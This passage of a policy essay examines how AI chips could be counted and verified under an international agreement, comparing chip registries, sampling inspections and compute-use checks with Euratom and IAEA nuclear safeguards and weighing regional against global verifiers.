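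A chip account could record each chip's identity, owner, location and use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a registry that covers all of these except use. Data-centre operators would register the chips they own and their locations, and update the entry when a chip changes hands. International inspectors would check that a random sample of the listed chips was present, and cameras could be used to detect removals between visits. Scher and Thiergart think such a registry is highly feasible within a year. The opening inventory would be the hardest part, since millions of AI chips already exist and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

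Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes a Hardware Inventory Report modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that plants send in after a stocktaking. The report would list the chips in a data centre along with its other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. AI developers or data-centre operators would send it confidentially to a central authority. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low because nobody has the power to demand such reports.

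These ratings differ because they concern different obstacles. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and ask how quickly they could set up a registry, while Krawec asks who could compel companies to report. A regional accountant would partly solve the problem Krawec raises. The European Union can impose duties on companies directly, as Euratom's rules for nuclear operators show, so it could start collecting inventories before any global agreement existed.

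Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask for much more. Organisations that own or use thousands of chips would declare both their ownership and their use, including the models, training data and code. A verifier would then check that these declarations were correct and complete, the distinction that became central to nuclear safeguards after Iraq. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways of doing this:

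- security features inside the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think states could eventually become confident in such checks, but that violators could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look at what the United States could do within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective for establishing where chips are, and give the same rating to a remote method that times a chip's replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 km away. They rate neither of their two methods for checking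 how chips are used above medium.

| What the account records | How a verifier could check it | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and owner | Compare serial numbers with a registry | Within a year (Scher and Thiergart); near-term (Ansari) |
| Location | Visit the site, or time the chip's replies | Visits possible now, timing near-term (Ansari) |
| Use, according to the operator | Read billing and customer records | Possible now, but only one provider at a time (Ansari) |
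| Use, according to other evidence | Examine logs on the chips, tap their connections or rerun part of a job | Still needs research (Ansari; Baker and colleagues) |

Across 20 mechanisms, Ansari finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. For example, chips that meter their own work might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. A regional accounting body founded soon could therefore keep good records of where chips are but only poor records of what they do.

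### How chips differ from plutonium

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are whole objects with serial numbers. A plutonium plant's accounts can show 2 kg missing with nobody at fault. If a data centre should hold 20,000 chips and holds 19,998, the operator can identify the two missing chips from their serial numbers. If they failed and went back to the manufacturer, the operator should have a record of it.

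However, knowing that a chip is in place tells inspectors much less about its use than knowing that nuclear fuel is in place. To make a bomb, a state has to take plutonium out of the plant, which leaves the accounts short. A chip can train any model while it sits in a monitored rack, so someone can break a rule about training without moving any chips, by sending the job over a network from another continent.

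Remote rental also causes a problem that Euratom never had. Suppose the rule applies to training jobs above 10^25 operations, and a developer rents chips in three regions and runs 4 × 10^24 operations in each. Each regional accountant could truthfully report that no job in its region had crossed the threshold, although the total was 1.2 × 10^25. To add up the parts, the global verifier would need the underlying records, including the customers' names. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether such methods can work for the largest models.

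### Two hundred missing chips

Suppose a region declares a data centre with 20,000 chips, but 200 of them have been secretly moved elsewhere. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each chip picked has a 99 per cent chance of being present, so the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing after checking only 1.5 per cent of the declared total.

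If only 50 chips were missing, inspectors checking the same sample would find a gap 53 per cent of the time. But the training that worries Baker and colleagues takes thousands of chips, so a thief who took 50 at a time would have to rob many sites. Inspectors who checked a sample at each of five of those sites would find at least one gap about 98 per cent of the time. Random checks therefore protect better against the theft of chips than of plutonium, because a single plant can hold enough plutonium for a bomb.

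All this assumes that the inspector can recognise a real chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, the scheme replaced equipment that had already gone with dummy servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who checked only the stickers would have found nothing wrong. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works, checking the labels for signs of tampering and verifying the identity of everyone who receives the inspectors.

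### Another 20,000 chips at an undeclared site

Suppose that all 20,000 declared chips are in place, but another 20,000 are in a building that the region has not declared. Inspectors could not find the undeclared chips by checking a sample of the declared ones, or even by counting all the declared ones.

To find undeclared chips, the verifier needs a list that is independent of the region's own accounts. Suppose the region has declared 20,000 chips, but manufacturers' records show that 45,000 went into the region and other records show that 5,000 of those have since left or been scrapped. The region should then have 40,000 chips. Checking all 20,000 declared chips would not reveal the other 20,000. But if the verifier picked ten of the 40,000 serial numbers at random and looked them up in the regional accounts, there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one was absent (1 − 0.5^10).

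Baker and colleagues propose this kind of check, in which a verifier follows random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. The check looks practical for new chips because very few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

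Chips are harder to track after the first sale, when they often pass through distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents low for effectiveness, partly because people can forge the documents. American export records also show how many chips have gone to a buyer over time, but not how many the buyer still has.

Electricity use could provide another clue. If each chip and its share of the cooling needed 1.5 kW, the undeclared site would draw 30 MW. A grid operator would know about a customer of that size, but Ansari notes that power data alone is not enough to tell AI training from, say, climate simulation. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. They do not want a verification system to depend on it, because smaller sites are too easy to hide among other computers.

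People who know about the site may therefore be the best source. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants among those who would have information about a hidden data centre. They admit that nobody knows how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

### A forbidden job on declared chips

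In the last case, the region has declared all its chips and every one is in place, but they are running a training job that the agreement forbids. Counting the chips would not detect this violation. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 20,000 chips can perform 10^25 in about two weeks, so an inspector who came once a quarter could find every chip in place both before and after the job.

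A verifier could check how the chips are used by drawing up a balance like the one for plutonium, in chip-hours instead of kilograms. In a 30-day month, 20,000 chips have 14.4 million chip-hours available, and the declared jobs and idle time should add up to that figure. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors that measure power and other signals to estimate how much work the chips actually did.

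This brings back the measurement error that counting had avoided. An error of 5 per cent would be 720,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 1,000 chips running all month. At the speed assumed above, those chips would reach 10^25 operations in about nine and a half months. A violator could therefore hide a large training job within the error by spreading it over many months, much as a state could hide the removal of a bomb's worth of plutonium by taking it slowly.

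Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a method that works better against a violator who uses fewer chips for longer. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine the records of a random sample of chips. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 chips spend a month on a forbidden job, and each has a 10 per cent chance of keeping a snapshot from it. A randomly chosen chip then has a 1 per cent chance of holding one, and 300 checks would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If the violator used 1,000 chips for two months instead, each check would be half as likely to find a snapshot, but inspectors would make twice as many checks, so the chance of detection would still be about 95 per cent. Shavit calculates that stretching out a job raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent.

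Inspectors would also have to tell a forbidden snapshot from a permitted one. They could take two snapshots from a declared job, rerun the training between them on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the declared code and data produce the second from the first. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fake results, so inspectors would need further tests. Ansari thinks the whole approach still needs research and development.

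Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler approach for data centres that only need to run finished models. Operators would connect chips in small groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they would be inefficient for a large training job. An inspector could check the wiring, which is much easier than checking software. But developers keep finding ways to train with slower connections, and Ansari cites work that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by a factor of about a hundred.

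A violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification system's chance of success as roughly that of its weakest part. If a verifier would detect missing chips 95 per cent of the time, a hidden site 40 per cent and a forbidden computing job 20 per cent, a careful violator would run the forbidden job and escape detection 80 per cent of the time. Raising the detection rate for missing chips to 99 per cent would not change that.

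### How far to rely on a regional accountant

The case for relying on a regional accountant is strongest for checking how companies use their chips, because the evidence includes customer records, code and models, which developers guard closely. Euratom's founders wanted to keep out industrial spies, and AI developers would probably also prefer a regional body to inspectors from rival countries. Secure hardware might eventually let a global verifier test a model and receive only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions could withstand a determined attack, so for now a regional body may be the only outsider that companies will admit.

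A global verifier has much less reason to leave the counting to the region when the items are chips, because checking a serial number, unlike weighing plutonium, takes no laboratory. If each chip took two minutes, one inspector could check 300 in ten hours. If the verifier instead let the region do those checks and repeated only 30 of its own choosing, it would save nine hours of work but have only a 26 per cent chance of detecting 200 missing chips that the region was trying to conceal.

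Rival governments would also want independent observation, for the reasons the Soviet bloc gave in the 1960s. The United Nations brief states that self-reporting "does not replace the need for external oversight and verification". That passage is about AI developers, but the argument also applies to governments, because a regional accountant would be external to the companies but not to the states that own or host them.

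According to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026), the Abu Dhabi company G42 plans to control the American chips in its data centres under a new framework, to reassure Washington. A company that monitors its own data centres gives less assurance than Euratom did, since Euratom's inspectors at least did not work for the plants they inspected.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) distinguishes two kinds of global body, with a spectrum between them. One would certify whole jurisdictions, and the other, like the IAEA, would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. A body that certified jurisdictions could approve a regional accountant's rules and procedures and leave the monitoring and inspection to it. The global body would then be in the position American officials once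 were with Euratom, able to examine its methods but not to visit its plants.

### Conditions for using regional records

The global verifier would first have to make its own random selection of chips to check. It should choose the serial numbers shortly before a visit and draw some from the manufacturers' lists, so that undeclared chips could also be selected. An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, also recommends inspections at short notice and at random times.

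The data would have to be authentic. A sticker is easy to copy, but some chips leave the factory with a secret key. The verifier could ask such a chip to sign a new random number, which a dummy server could not do. Scher and Thiergart suspect that today's chips would not protect their keys against a capable state, and anyone who extracted a key could make another device impersonate the chip. Ansari argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find. To be useful, signed records should also go directly to the global verifier, as camera images from European nuclear plants now go to Vienna as well as Luxembourg.

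The verifier would need the right to repeat any check without the region's permission, and without a ceiling like the one the IAEA accepted in 1973. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could repeat a check by asking a chip's user, at short notice, to send back that particular chip. They call the method novel and rate it highly effective. The verifier could examine the chip in its own laboratory, as the IAEA does with plutonium samples.

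It would also need information that the region does not control, including data on chip sales and power use, and reports from whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues recommend regular personal contact between a verifier and companies' employees, so that employers cannot easily silence them. If whistleblowers could report only to the regional accountant, that body would be the first to hear any accusation against itself. This would be unwise, given that the Commission stayed silent for years about the uranium that vanished at sea.

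Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a monitoring network that would combine data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically. They want automatic inspections because governments seldom accuse a country with a powerful protector, so inspections that depend on an accusation tend not to happen. A regional bloc with large members could offer such protection.

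A regional arrangement must also specify what happens if these conditions fail. Article 19 of the 1973 agreement is too drastic for ordinary disputes. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a more practical remedy. If its technical body cannot get enough assurance about how an operator is using its chips, the operator must switch them off, and the body must keep verifying that they stay off. This would be expensive for the operator, but it could apply to a single data centre, and it would give a region a strong reason to cooperate before a dispute began.

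### The limits of the nuclear comparison

Chips leave no physical trace like the uranium particles that IAEA inspectors look for, so the search for undeclared chips would depend more on sales records and informants. A region that controlled both could hide more than a nuclear state can.

The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium is based on physics that hardly changes, whereas the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling as methods improve. Baker and colleagues conclude that no verification system could indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading, and that verification should instead focus on the most advanced models. A regional accounting body would have to keep revising which chips it counted, and if it did so more slowly than the global verifier, their records would no longer match.

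Late detection is also less useful for AI chips than for nuclear material. Someone who steals plutonium still has to make a weapon from it, and inspectors may recover the material in the meantime. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to many places, so an inspector who discovers the training run a month later may be unable to undo it. Continuous monitoring is therefore more important for chips than for most nuclear material, and periodic visits are less important.

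Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise further practical difficulties. Inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous, a judgment that identifying a substance does not require. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A regional body would have to compete for the same few experts as the global one, which is an argument for sharing staff.

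Politics may be the largest obstacle. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. They found that agreements among many countries had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous. They also expect governments to resist giving inspectors deep access to AI systems. A regional compute accountant would also face no pressure today comparable to what the Non-Proliferation Treaty put on Euratom.

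Belfield defends the nuclear comparison against the objection that AI is only software, noting that training a leading model takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy, which inspectors can monitor. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that nuclear verification has managed. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, and Baker recommends starting with a limited system for chips that governments can extend later.

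These arguments are convincing about the problem Euratom and the IAEA faced of how much evidence an outside body needs of its own before it can use an insider's records. That problem does not depend on radioactivity. But the comparison is a poor guide to detecting forbidden uses of chips, because nuclear inspection offers no equivalent method.

It also gives little help in deciding when a region should start counting. A verifier can check a region's accounts against the manufacturers' lists only while a few companies make nearly all the chips. Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. A region that began counting after that could omit chips from factories whose sales no outsider had recorded.
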